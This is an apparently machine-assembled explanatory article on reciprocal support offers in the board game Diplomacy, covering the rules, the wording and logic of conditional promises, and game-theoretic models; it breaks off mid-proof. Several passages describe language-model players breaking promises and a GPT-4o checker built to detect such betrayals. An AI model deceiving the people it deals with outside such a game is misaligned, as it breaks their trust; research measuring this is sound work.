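# Mutual support offers in Diplomacy when both sides move at once: meaning, representation and betrayal scoring

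## What is a same-phase reciprocal offer, and how does Diplomacy resolve it?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for up to seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Chance plays no part after players draw lots for their countries. Every piece has the same strength, so an attack on another piece fails unless a second piece supports it, and that piece often belongs to another player. Players therefore spend much of their time bargaining. After talking, they each write orders in secret, then all reveal them at once.

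A same-phase reciprocal offer is a bargain, such as "support me here and I'll support you there", in which the act a player requests and the act they promise belong to the same set of orders. Each player's help seems to depend on the other's, but neither can find out what the other has done until both have committed themselves. One can read the offer as a conditional promise, which binds only if the other side does its part, or as half of a joint exchange, a single agreement under which each party owes its own part. The two readings can lead to different verdicts when the bargain goes wrong, which matters for any program meant to judge whether players kept their word.

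### Powers, orders and phases

In *The Rules of Diplomacy* (Wizards of the Coast, 2008, fifth edition), each player runs one of seven powers: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia or Turkey. The map consists of land and sea provinces, and 34 of the land provinces are supply centres. A power can maintain one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each supply centre it controls, and the first power to control 18 centres wins. Armies move over land and fleets through the seas and along the coasts, normally one province at a time. A province can hold only one unit at a time.

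The game year has a spring half and an autumn half. Each begins with negotiation, which lasts 30 minutes before the first set of orders and 15 minutes before every later one. Players may say whatever they like, talk privately in twos and threes, eavesdrop, spread rumours and sign documents, but nothing they say or sign binds them. In one rulebook diagram, the Russian player has falsely told Germany that his army will leave Prussia. Germany orders an army into Prussia and a fleet into the province behind it, but the Russian army stays put and nothing moves. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* (2023), written for a newer edition, also treats lying as part of the game, but warns that a player who lies all the time will end up without allies.

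Players then have about five minutes to write their orders, and the rules forbid conversation while they write and read them out. An order is a player's written instruction to one unit to hold, move, support another unit or, for a fleet at sea, carry an army across the water (a convoy). Players reveal all the orders together, and the orders take effect at the same time. Each such step of the game year is called a phase, with the spring moves making up one phase and the autumn moves another. Retreats have their own short step, as do the building and removal of units after the autumn moves, and players carry out these steps in writing and without discussion.

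A legal order stands even if the player wrote it by mistake. Nobody can take it back after seeing what the others wrote.

### Support

A unit ordered to support gives up its own move to add its strength to another unit's move or defence. Each unit has a strength of one, plus one for each valid support it receives, and an attack succeeds only if its strength is higher than the defender's. An attack with one support therefore beats an unsupported defender, while equal strengths leave both units where they were, which players call a standoff. A unit that loses its province must retreat to a free neighbouring one or leave the board.

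A supporting unit must be able to move into the province where it gives support, but it need not be next to the unit it is helping. An army cannot support anything into a sea province, since no army can go there, and a fleet cannot support an attack on an inland province. The support must also match the other unit's order. Wizards of the Coast gives the example of an army in Bohemia supporting an army in Munich into Silesia when the Munich army has been ordered to Tyrolia. The support fails and does not become support for something else.

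A player's units can support another player's units on the same terms as their own. The supported player need not consent and cannot refuse, except that no support can help a power dislodge one of its own units. Agreement between players therefore does not affect how orders resolve. An English support for a French attack has the same strength whether England promised it, offered it unasked or wrote it by accident.

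An attack can cut a support, which means the support does not count even though the player ordered it. Any foreign attack on the supporting unit cuts its support, even if the attack fails, unless it comes from the province into which the support is going. An attack from that province cuts the support only if it drives the supporting unit out. (Rare further exceptions apply to armies that arrive by convoy.) Renegade Game Studios (2023) has since published a sixth edition of the rulebook. Cohen, in *New Rulebook Edition*, compared the two texts and found "a handful of substantive changes", the first of which concerns how games with a time limit may end. Renegade Game Studios' quick-start sheet for a related game, *Era of Empire*, contains much the same rule on cut support.

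A player may therefore order a support that fails because of what the enemy or the partner does. DPjudge, a program that resolves the game's orders, marks a support "void" if the supported unit did not receive the matching order. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game against one another, and only about half of the models' supports for moves succeeded. Most of the others failed because an attack cut the support or drove out the supporting unit, or because the order was legal but had no effect.

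### France's offer to England

Suppose France has armies in Burgundy and Belgium, England has an army in Kiel and a fleet in the North Sea, and Germany has an army in Munich and a fleet in Holland, both supply centres. During negotiations France writes to England: "Support me into Munich from Kiel and I'll support you into Holland from Belgium." England agrees.

In the game's notation, A stands for an army, F for a fleet, S for support, and a dash for a move. If both players keep their agreement, France orders A Bur–Mun and A Bel S English F Nth–Hol. England orders F Nth–Hol and A Kie S French A Bur–Mun.

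The geography allows all four orders. In Wizards of the Coast's sample game, a German army attacks Burgundy from Munich, so those two provinces touch. Another printed example moves an army from Holland to Belgium and a fleet from the North Sea to Holland in a single turn, so each of those pairs is adjacent too. La Gazette's *région munich*, a French article on Munich's importance, confirms the border between Kiel and Munich by listing Kiel and Burgundy among the seven provinces that an army in Munich can reach. Both supporting units are armies and both targets are on land, so each supporter could legally move to the target province itself.

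Germany's army in Munich and fleet in Holland cannot support each other because the two provinces are not adjacent. Each therefore defends with a strength of one. If both attackers give the support they promised, each attack has a strength of two, and Germany loses both provinces.

The table assumes that France and England both order their own attacks, that the German units hold, and that nobody else interferes.

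| France's army in Belgium | England's army in Kiel | Attack on Munich | Attack on Holland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports England | Supports France | 2 against 1: France takes Munich | 2 against 1: England takes Holland |
| Supports England | Withholds support | 1 against 1: attack fails | 2 against 1: England takes Holland |
| Withholds support | Supports France | 2 against 1: France takes Munich | 1 against 1: attack fails |
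| Withholds support | Withholds support | 1 against 1: attack fails | 1 against 1: attack fails |

The two middle rows are one-sided breaks, in which both players accepted an exchange but only one ordered the promised support. The last row is a mutual failure, in which neither did. In a one-sided break, the player who withheld support still gains a province and also has a unit free to do something else, since a supporting unit gives up its own move.

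Whether France gets into Munich doesn't show whether England kept its word. Suppose Germany orders its fleet in Holland to attack Kiel instead of holding. The attack fails, but it cuts England's support for France. This happens even though England's own attack drives the fleet out of Holland, because a unit that loses its province can still cut support elsewhere. France's attack on Munich then fails at one against one, and England takes Holland. The pieces end up where they would if England had withheld its support and Germany had held, so only the written orders distinguish the two cases.

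### Other exchanges within one phase

Two units can also support each other in place. Suppose the bargain over Munich and Holland has worked, and England's fleet in Holland is now next to France's army in Belgium. In the next phase, France can order A Bel S F Hol while England orders F Hol S A Bel, and each unit then defends with a strength of two. A unit giving support counts as staying put, so it can receive support at the same time. If an outsider attacks Belgium, the attack cuts Belgium's support for Holland, but Holland's support for Belgium still counts. If the English fleet tries to move instead of giving support, the French army gets no support, and its own support for the fleet fails because support for a unit in place lapses when that unit tries to move.

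In other exchanges, players promise each other to stay out of a province between them, which they often call a DMZ, for demilitarised zone. England starts the game with a fleet in London and France starts with one in Brest, and either fleet could move to the English Channel on the first turn. Both players gain some safety if neither does. If only one fleet enters, it sits next to a home supply centre of the player who kept the pact. If both try to enter, neither succeeds because they have equal strength. The Channel is therefore empty whether both players keep the pact or both break it, and an observer has to look at the orders to tell which happened. France can keep the promise by giving the fleet in Brest any order other than a move to the Channel.

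In an arranged standoff, players deliberately block each other's moves. Germany and Russia might agree to send armies into Silesia from Berlin and Warsaw, so that neither gets in and the province stays empty. This can also hurt a third player, because a dislodged unit may not retreat into a province left vacant by a standoff that turn. If one player breaks the agreement by not moving, the other takes Silesia and so gains more than the bargain promised. Russia could cheat less obviously by ordering its army from Warsaw to Silesia, as agreed, and supporting the move with an army in Prussia. Russia would then win the province by two to one, and a comparison that checked only for the promised move would miss the betrayal.

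Other kinds of help follow the same pattern. A fleet can convoy a foreign army, and three or more units, including foreign ones, can rotate through one another's provinces in a single phase, provided no two of them swap directly. If one unit in the ring stays where it is, it can block the others.

### Help now, repayment later

All these exchanges differ from a bargain that runs over two phases. France could have written, "Support me into Munich this spring and I'll support you into Holland in the autumn." England orders its support in the spring, and the players reveal their orders. France then sees what England did and has another round of negotiation before writing its promised support order.

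In this version, France already knows whether England met the condition by the time France has to act. France can refuse to help in the autumn if England withheld its support in the spring, but has no such excuse if England gave it. A third party can judge the bargain by checking the spring orders for England's support and then the autumn orders for France's.

England carries the risk because it helps first, and France may take Munich without returning the help. In the same-phase version, both players carry that risk at once and neither can limit it by waiting. The longer bargain, however, leaves time for the position to change. By the autumn, the French army may have lost Belgium or the German fleet may have left Holland, and France may be unable to keep its promise or have no reason to. Supply centres also change hands only after the autumn moves, so a unit that enters one in the spring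 and leaves in the autumn does not capture it. A French army that took Munich in the spring would normally need to stay there through the autumn for the centre to count.

Actual messages do not always make clear which kind of bargain is on offer. Duffy and colleagues reproduce one from autumn 1906 in a game where the language model Kimi-K2 played France. France demanded that Italy withdraw two armies "this turn" and promised to move a French army from Piedmont to Tuscany if Italy complied, but gave no date for its own move. It could have meant the same autumn, when both players would move at once and neither could check on the other, or the following spring, when it could first see whether Italy had withdrawn.

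### Games between language models

In the software that Duffy and colleagues built for language models to play Diplomacy, each model receives a written description of the board and then negotiates in rounds, three per phase in their main tests. The models write their messages simultaneously in each round, some to a single power and some to everyone. A reply to an offer can therefore come no earlier than the next round, and an offer made in the last round gets no reply before orders are due.

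After the negotiations, each model writes a private summary for itself. It is told to record the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out, and is warned that it will not have the full message log when it chooses its orders. It then submits its orders without seeing anyone else's, and a game engine resolves all the orders together.

The prompt for orders lists each unit's legal moves and its supports for units of the same power, but not its supports for foreign units, which the model has to work out from the map. If a model's answer is late or invalid, the software asks again and eventually has the unit hold by default. In the main tests, the engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders. A missing support may therefore mean that the model changed its mind, or only that it could not write the order correctly.

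A betrayal checker is a program or model that compares what a player promised with what the player ordered. Duffy and colleagues used two copies of the language model GPT-4o. The first extracted promises from the messages, and its instructions listed sentences of the form "If you..., then I..." as conditional promises. The second received those promises and the later actions, and had to label each promise true if the sender had kept it and false otherwise.

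The sender's own orders show whether they broke a promise such as "I won't enter the Channel". France's offer to England is harder to judge because the result depends on what kind of agreement the two players made. In the last row of the table, neither player supports the other. If France made a conditional promise, its condition was never met, so France did not break it. If England's agreement was the mirror image of that promise, England did not break its promise either, and the checker finds no betrayal even though both players ignored the exchange they had agreed on. But if they agreed to a joint exchange, each owed a support and neither gave it, so the checker should find two betrayals. The messages and the orders are the same in both cases. France also cannot claim that it withheld support because it saw England do so, since it wrote its orders before it could see England's.

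England's promise can also be hard to detect, because England may have written only "Agreed". France's message states what France will do, but it mentions England's support only as a request. If England then withholds its support while France delivers, a checker that looks for promises one message at a time may miss the betrayal.

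## What does the sentence "support me and I'll support you" say?

France's offer to England has two clauses. "Support me into Munich from Kiel" is an imperative, the form people use for requests and commands. "I'll support you into Holland from Belgium" is a statement about what France will do. One can read the whole offer as the conditional "if you support me, I'll support you", which describes what will follow if England helps but doesn't ask for that help. One can also read it as a request plus a promise, in which case France is asking for England's support.

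The first reading needs explaining, since "and" doesn't normally mean "if". Yuasa and Sadock (2002) build on a 1997 proposal by Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff about sentences such as "You drink one more can of beer and I'm leaving". Under that proposal, the two clauses have equal rank in grammar, but the first is subordinate in meaning, like an if-clause. The speaker is not claiming that anyone will drink another can. On this view, English has an ordinary "and" and a conditional one, and France could have used either.

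### Tests for a request

William Starr, a philosopher of language, compares three sentences of this form in *Conjoining imperatives and declaratives*. In "Make tortillas and I'll make chile", the speaker wants the tortillas. "Screw up the tortillas and I'll rub a chile in your eye" is a threat, and "Make tortillas and you'll need flour" is neutral information. Diplomacy players can use all three. France might threaten England with "Enter the Channel and I'll attack London", or advise it with "Take Munich and you'll need a second army to hold it".

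Several tests separate a real request from the other two:

- **Adding "please".** Culicover and Jackendoff observed that "please" fits the tortillas-and-chile kind of sentence but not threats or neutral information. "Please support me into Munich and I'll support you into Holland" is natural. "Please enter the Channel and I'll attack London" works only as sarcasm.
- **Adding the opposite instruction.** This is Starr's own test. After the threat, France can continue "So stay out of the Channel". After the advice, it can continue "But don't take Munich". After the offer, neither "So don't support me" nor "But don't support me" makes sense, because France has just asked for support.
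- **Adding an emphatic "do".** Starr cites a study by Scontras and Gibson (2011), who found that "do" made threats and neutral sentences much less acceptable to ordinary speakers but did no such harm to requests. "Do support me into Munich and I'll support you into Holland" passes.

By each test, France's offer is a request. But the tests do not divide the sentences perfectly. *Imperatives Under Coordination* (Keshet and Medeiros, 2019) takes another test from Culicover and Jackendoff. Under this test, words like "any", which normally need a negative, a question or an "if", can appear in the first clause only when the "and" is conditional. The paper also gives the example "Run even one second faster than your rival, and you'll win the race". The phrase "even one" points to a conditional, yet the speaker plainly wants the runner to go faster. So a speaker can use the conditional "and" while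 wanting the thing described.

Keshet and Medeiros argue that every true imperative in these sentences carries some instruction, even in a threat. They asked people to rate sentences on a five-point scale and analysed the answers of 69 participants. In one item, a driver warns a friend who is always late. "Still be upstairs when I pull up tonight and I'll leave without you" gives the friend time to act, whereas "Still be upstairs right now and I'm leaving without you" does not. Participants rated the "right now" imperatives nearly half a point below both the imperatives that left time to act and matching statements that began "You're still...". The differences are modest, and every item used the verb "be", but they fit the idea that an imperative needs something the hearer can still do. England can still do what France asks until it has written its orders.

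### What France promises

Even if France made both a request and a promise, the promise may be conditional. According to Starr, someone who says "Make tortillas and I'll make chile" is committed to making chile only if the other person makes tortillas.

In his explanation, the imperative ranks possibilities in which the hearer complies above those in which the hearer does not, and makes compliance the current topic. The "will" in the second clause refers back to that topic, so it applies only to the possibilities in which the hearer complies. France's offer involves four combinations of support. The request ranks the two in which England supports France above the other two. The promise excludes the combination in which England supports France and France withholds. The case in which neither supports the other remains possible, though France did not ask for it.

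On Starr's account, the first clause of a conditional "and" sets the topic without ranking anything. The promise is the same with either "and", so France owes the same thing whichever it used. The choice affects only whether France has asked England for support, which matters because a request gives England something to agree to.

Starr developed this account partly in reply to Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou (2017). Other linguists had explained the hidden condition by comparison with sentences like "You should make tortillas and I'll make chile", where the earlier "should" sets the range of "will". Von Fintel and Iatridou pointed out that the comparison often fails. "Invest in this company and you will become rich" is fine, but "You must invest in this company and you will become rich" is odd. Starr replies that the second sentence is odd because being required to invest doesn't make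 anyone rich. "Must" sounds fine when the requirement is part of a familiar sequence of events, as in "You must contact your superior and she will explain your next mission". Both sides accept that the sentence contains a hidden condition but disagree about how it gets there.

When "and" joins the two clauses, the condition is the whole first clause, including any negation, as another of von Fintel and Iatridou's examples shows. "Don't park there! You'll be towed" means that you'll be towed if you do park, but "Don't park there and you'll be towed" means that you'll be towed if you don't. So if France writes "Don't enter the Channel and I'll stay out too", it promises to stay out if England does.

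### Other ways to word the offer

"If you support me into Munich, I'll support you into Holland" makes the same promise but isn't grammatically a request. England will guess that France wants the support, but France could add "I'm not asking you to, though" without contradicting itself. The same addition would be awkward after the version with "and".

"I'll support you into Holland, please support me into Munich" is a bigger change. The promise now comes first, so "will" has no earlier clause to take a condition from. Starr treats sentences that put the statement first, such as "I love you and don't you forget it", as ordinary conjunctions. Taken literally, the sentence commits France to giving its support whatever England does. France may have meant a bargain, and England may have understood one, but the evidence for that would have to come from the rest of the conversation.

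"Let's support each other" proposes that the two players act together, without making either player's support a condition of the other's. It is only a suggestion until England answers. If England says yes, the natural paraphrase is "we'll each support the other", so this wording is the closest of the four to a joint exchange. It is also the vaguest, since it names no units or provinces.

### "And if you don't, I won't"

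In 1971, Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described a common inference from conditionals, using the sentence "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars". Strictly, the speaker hasn't said what happens if the lawn stays unmown, but hearers often conclude that they won't get the money. Geis and Zwicky called this conditional perfection, because the hearer completes "if" into "if and only if". Von Fintel (2001), in *Conditional Strengthening*, discusses it as an inference that strengthens how people understand a conditional but isn't part of its literal meaning. A speaker can cancel the inference, as France would by writing, "If you support me, I'll support you, and I'll probably support you anyway."

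England will normally draw the inference, since France would have little reason to mention Munich if it meant to help in Holland regardless. England can reasonably conclude that France will owe nothing if England withholds support. It would be strange to conclude that France has also promised to withhold its own support, because France would then break its word by helping a partner who had not helped, and that would be generous, or perhaps naive, but hardly treacherous.

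Perfection turns the offer into "I'll support you if and only if you support me," which is true when both players give support and also when neither does. Someone who checks only whether the two orders match will therefore find nothing wrong when neither player gives support.

"I'll support you only if you support me" rules out French support without English support, but it doesn't promise that France will support England if England supports France. A deceptive French player could send it, receive England's support, give none in return and truthfully say that they had never promised any.

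### When the condition fails

Suppose France tells England "If you support me, I'll support you", and England does not support France. Accounts of conditionals disagree about whether France's sentence was true, and Dorothy Edgington sets out the main ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001). On the truth-table account, which Gottlob Frege made part of modern logic, a conditional is false only when its condition is true and its consequence false. France's sentence then amounts to "either you don't support me, or I support you", which is true because England did not support France. Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1936 that a conditional has no truth value when its condition is false.

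| England supports France | France supports England | Truth-table account | De Finetti's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | No | False | False |
| No | Yes | True | Neither true nor false |
| No | No | True | Neither true nor false |

There is a good argument for the truth table. Suppose you know only that at least one of the two balls in a bag is red. You can conclude that if the first isn't red, the second is. Similarly, if you know only that England won't support France without getting support in return, you can conclude that if England supports France, France will support England.

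The truth-table reading has a problem when the condition is unlikely. The figures in Edgington's job-offer example also fit Diplomacy. Suppose an observer thinks England is 90 per cent likely to withhold support, and that France is only 10 per cent likely to give support if England does. The truth-table conditional is true whenever England withholds support and whenever both players give it, so its probability is 0.90 + (0.10 × 0.10), or 91 per cent. On this reading France's offer is very probably true, even though France would almost certainly betray England if England kept its side. This seems a serious fault in any account of what England wants to know when it asks whether France means what it wrote.

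The alternative is to suppose that England gives its support and ask how likely France is then to give its own, which gives 10 per cent. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described this procedure and added that these degrees of belief become void if the condition turns out false (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*). Adams (1965), in *Logic of Conditionals*, likewise held that "true" has no clear ordinary sense for such conditionals, particularly when the condition proves false. De Finetti's table also gives 10 per cent, because he took a conditional's probability to be the chance that it is true given that it is either true or false.

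To illustrate, suppose you bet that France will support England if England supports France. You win if both give support and lose if only England does. If England doesn't support France, the bet is off and you get your stake back.

De Finetti's account has problems when a speaker joins two conditionals with "and". In Edgington's example, a mother promises her children the beach if it doesn't rain and the cinema if it does. One of the two conditions must fail, so the whole promise can never be true on de Finetti's truth table, although the children have good reason to rely on it. France might similarly write, "If you support me, I'll support you into Holland, and if you don't, I'll attack Kiel." It makes sense to judge the two parts separately and set aside the one whose condition was not met.

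### Promising a conditional and promising on a condition

A promise, unlike a prediction, commits the speaker to act, so it matters whether the condition is part of what is promised. France might promise to make a conditional true ("I promise that if you support me, I support you"), or it might make a promise that takes effect only if England supports it ("If you support me, I promise to support you"). The two sound alike in ordinary speech, but under the truth-table account France can keep the first promise either by supporting England or by making sure that England does not support France.

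In Edgington's case of this kind, Fred wants to give the Kant lectures, and his head of department promises to arrange it if he stays on in his post. She then does everything she can to prevent him from staying on. Suppose France similarly prevents England from giving support, by using a false warning about Russia to persuade it to keep its army in Kiel for defence. The false warning is a wrong separate from any breach of the promise. If France promised only the truth-table conditional, it has kept its word. If its promise was to take effect when England gave support, it never took effect, so France has neither kept nor broken it.

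Defenders of the truth table can reply that people understand some ways of fulfilling a promise to be unacceptable, even if no one says so. Edgington thinks this stretches the idea too far, and it does seem simpler to say that France promised support on a condition, and never promised to make "either you don't support me, or I support you" true.

Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals would give a harsher result. On his theory, a conditional is true if its second half holds in the possible situation that meets the condition and is otherwise most like the actual one. When both players withhold support, France presumably would not have supported England even if England had supported France, because France wrote its orders without seeing England's. France would therefore have broken its promise. Edgington rejects this treatment of promises. Someone who promises to see a doctor if the pain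 gets worse has not broken the promise if the pain gets better, even if they would never have gone. France may well have been insincere, but insincerity is different from breaking a promise.

### What the wording leaves open

France can make its own support conditional or unconditional, and can include or omit a request for England's support, but it cannot commit England. If France requests support and England answers "Agreed", England has presumably promised to give it. The same answer to "If you support me, I'll support you" might mean only that England understands the terms.

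The offer also doesn't specify when each side will give its support. Starr notes that the links people infer between clauses like these are mostly about time. For example, one contacts the superior, and then she explains the mission. A reader may therefore picture England helping first and France returning the help later, which is possible over two phases but not within one. If France had written "Agree to support me and I'll support you", it could have checked whether the condition was met before writing its orders.

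## Can one player's order depend on another's in the same phase?

A player can't make an order depend on another player's order in the same phase, because all orders are revealed at once. France can't carry out a plan to support England if England supports France, since it would have to see England's orders before writing its own. It can make its support depend on anything it can check before then, such as whether England has said "Agreed", has an army in Kiel, or kept its last promise.

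Game theorists build this limit into the definition of a strategy, a rule for choosing an action from what the player knows at the time. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) models two parties who negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then perform it over several steps. Each party bases its next action on its past observations, private information, the contract and the messages, but not on the other party's current action. One model player, the "conditional complier", keeps the contract until it observes a breach and then switches to protecting itself.

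That works for a contract that runs for many weeks. In a one-phase exchange, France can't observe a breach until after it has written its orders. A conditional complier would therefore give its support every time, just like a player who always keeps their word, and a partner who meant to cheat would receive that support without giving any in return.

France can follow the rule "I'll support you if I expect you to support me", because it can form that expectation before orders are due, based on England's past conduct, England's interests and the tone of the messages. If the expectation is wrong, France either supports a partner who gives nothing back or lets down one who kept the bargain.

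### Conditional orders on the e-mail Judge

The Judge, a program for playing Diplomacy by e-mail that Ken Lowe first wrote in the late 1980s, lets players write conditional orders. According to *The Diplomacy Judge User's Manual* (Blau, 2004), a player can name a future phase and then enter a condition, the orders to use if it is true, and other orders to use if it is false. Each condition names a province and, optionally, a power and a type of unit. It is true if such a unit is in that province at the beginning of the named phase. Players can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

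An older help file, *Syntax for Orders* (1991), gives an example for autumn 1905 for a player with units in Kiel and Munich. If there is no French army in the Ruhr and there is a Russian unit in Prussia or Silesia, the Kiel unit moves to Berlin with support from Munich. Otherwise it moves to the Ruhr, also with support from Munich. The player can write these orders before knowing where the French and Russian units will be.

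These conditions can refer to where units are but not to their orders. France could make an order depend on an English army being in Kiel, but not on that army supporting France. Blau adds that players can't use conditions for the current phase at all. They would be of little use there, since players can normally see where every unit is.

Conditional orders are more useful for a bargain over two phases. Suppose England is to support France into Munich in the spring, and France is to support England into Holland in the autumn. Before the spring moves, France could store an autumn order for its army in Belgium to support England's North Sea fleet into Holland if a French army is in Munich. But a French army in Munich is only indirect evidence of English support. If the German army had left, France could have entered unaided, and England would get support it hadn't earned. If a German attack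 had cut England's support, France would have failed to get in, and England would get nothing despite keeping its promise. France could also cancel the stored order before the autumn deadline, so England would still have to trust France.

### When withholding always pays

The invented payoffs below show when expecting support is a good enough reason to give it. Suppose receiving support adds 3 to a player's payoff, and giving it subtracts 1 because the supporting unit gives up its own move. If both players give support, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If only one does, that player gets −1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get 0. The table lists France's payoff first.

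| | England supports | England withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **France supports** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **France withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If England supports France, France gets 2 by returning the support and 3 by withholding it. If England withholds, France gets −1 by giving support and 0 by withholding. Withholding is better by 1 in both cases.

Greater confidence in England doesn't change France's best choice. Let *p* be the probability, in France's view, that England will give support. On average, France gets 3*p* − 1 by supporting and 3*p* by withholding, so withholding is better by 1 whatever *p* is, because France's order can't affect England's.

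England faces the same choice. If both players care only about this phase, they both withhold and get 0, although each could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a player gives up 1 to give the other 2.

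With these payoffs and nothing to enforce the bargain, only the prospect of future dealings can make support worthwhile. Suppose that after each phase the same exchange comes up again with probability *d*, and that each player gives support until the other fails to, and never again after that. A player who keeps the bargain gets 2 now, 2 more with probability *d*, and so on, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *d*). A player who breaks it gets 3 once and then nothing. Keeping the bargain is at least as good when 2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3, which requires *d* to be at least one third.

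That condition isn't demanding, but the calculation makes cooperation look easier to sustain than it is in Diplomacy. Fronts move and players are eliminated, so the same two players may not get another chance to exchange equally useful supports. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that this kind of rational cooperation requires players not to know when the repetition will end. If a Diplomacy game has an announced final year, nobody can earn later help by giving support in the last phase. Purely self-interested players would withhold support then, which removes the reason to give it in the phase before, and so on back to the start.

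### When betrayal has a price

Now suppose that a player who takes support and gives none loses 2 of the 3 points. If England takes Holland this way, for example, France might attack it from Belgium in the next phase. Or England might simply dislike cheating a partner who kept their word. The economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, note that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if they want to cooperate when the other player does. The payoffs are now:

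| | England supports | England withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **France supports** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **France withholds** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

France now does better by supporting if England supports (2 against 1), and by withholding if England withholds (0 against −1). Its best order therefore depends on *p*. By supporting, it gets 2 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise:

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

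If France withholds support, it gets 1 with probability *p*, the chance that England supports France, and 0 otherwise, for an average of *p*. Supporting England averages 3*p* − 1, which is greater than *p* when *p* > 1/2. France should therefore support England if it thinks England is more likely than not to support France.

Supporting is the better choice when *p* is greater than *c*/*k*, where *k* is the penalty for betrayal and *c* is what France loses by giving support. With *k* = 2 and *c* = 1, the threshold is one half. If *c* stays at 1, raising *k* to 3 lowers the threshold to one third, while a *k* of 1 or less means supporting is never the better choice. The value of the support France hopes to receive doesn't affect the threshold, because France can't obtain that support by giving its own.

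England is making the same calculation about France. Both give support if both are confident, and both withhold it if both are doubtful. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could have done better by changing only its own order. Both prefer the equilibrium in which they support each other, so they have a reason to talk.

### Can talk change what the other player expects?

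Economists call messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and can't be verified. Diplomacy negotiations fit the description well. Such messages can still affect the game if the listener believes them, and Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for whether a listener should:

- **Self-committing.** If the listener believed the message, the speaker would have a reason to carry it out.
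- **Self-signalling.** The speaker wants the listener to believe the message only if it is true.

A message about where to meet for dinner passes both. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to. If he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. She has no reason to name a restaurant she doesn't intend to visit, because then she would eat alone.

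France's promise "I'll support you into Holland" is neither self-committing nor self-signalling when France always does better by withholding support. France would gain by withholding even if England believed the promise, and it wants England's support whatever it plans to do itself. With a penalty of 2 for betrayal, the promise becomes self-committing, because if England believes it and gives support, France gets 2 by keeping it and only 1 by breaking it. The promise still isn't self-signalling. If France plans to withhold, it gets 1 with England's support and 0 without it, so it has a reason to make the promise anyway.

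Robert Aumann raised this problem in 1990 with a game that has the same structure. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who has decided on rabbits gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts stag, so he will promise to hunt stag too. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness's *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, 1998). If he is right, England learns nothing from France's promise, because France would make it whether or not it intended to keep it.

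Farrell discussed Aumann's criticism in 1988, before it appeared in print, and replied that its force depends on when the speaker decides. If France has already chosen to withhold support when it writes to England, the criticism is compelling. If France writes first and chooses afterwards, Farrell thought matters were "rather unclear", because France may expect England to believe the promise and give support, in which case France's own best order is to support England. Farrell and Rabin later accepted the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate.

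Charness tested both possibilities with students in Barcelona, using games like the stag hunt in which one player in each pair could send a written message. When senders wrote the message before choosing their move, 90 per cent of promises to cooperate led to cooperation by both players. When senders had to choose their move first, and receivers knew this, the figure was 46 per cent, and the results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders usually promised to cooperate, but 90 per cent of all moves were defections. The results support Farrell's distinction and suggest that a promise is much less reliable when the speaker gains by breaking it even if the other side cooperates.

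England can't know when France made up its mind, even though Diplomacy players negotiate before they write their orders. On the Judge, players can submit orders at the start of a phase and revise them until the program processes it. France may therefore have entered an order that betrays England before sending the offer, or it may intend to keep its promise and change its mind later.

Farrell and Rabin also discuss an offer worded much like France's, in which one of two competing firms tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Farrell and Rabin take this to mean that both firms will restrict output until one cheats, and then go back to competing. The proposal is self-committing if the firms care enough about future profits. It isn't self-signalling, because the speaker would profit from the rival's restraint for at least one period even if it did not intend to cut its own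 output. Farrell and Rabin still do not conclude that such talk is harmless, and they cite experiments and antitrust law in support.

### Programs that read each other's code

To make its order truly conditional on England's in the same phase, France would need to know something in advance that settles what England's order will be. Each player could submit a program instead of an order, and each program would receive the other's code before choosing its order. France's program could then read the rule that will produce England's order, though not the order itself, and England could no longer change that rule.

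Moshe Tennenholtz studied games of this kind in 2004 and introduced program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player could get a better payoff by submitting a different program while the others stayed the same. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes it as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The earliest cooperative example, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), is "Cooperate if the opponent's program is equal to this program; else Defect".

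Suppose France and England both submit that program in the game where withholding support always scores higher than giving it. The programs match, so both players give support and get 2. If France submits anything else, England's program withholds support, and France can get at most 0. Neither player gains by switching programs, even if they play only once.

However, this program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players who wrote the same rule in slightly different ways would defect against each other. Having each program simulate the other doesn't solve the problem, because France's program would have to simulate England's program simulating France's, and so on without end.

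Barasz and colleagues instead describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, rather than both defecting for lack of proof, because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a suitable formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

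Let S be the statement that France's program and England's program both give support. The argument then has three steps:

1. If S is provable, each program can find a proof that the other will give support.
2. Each program is written to give support when it finds such a proof, so both do, and S is true.
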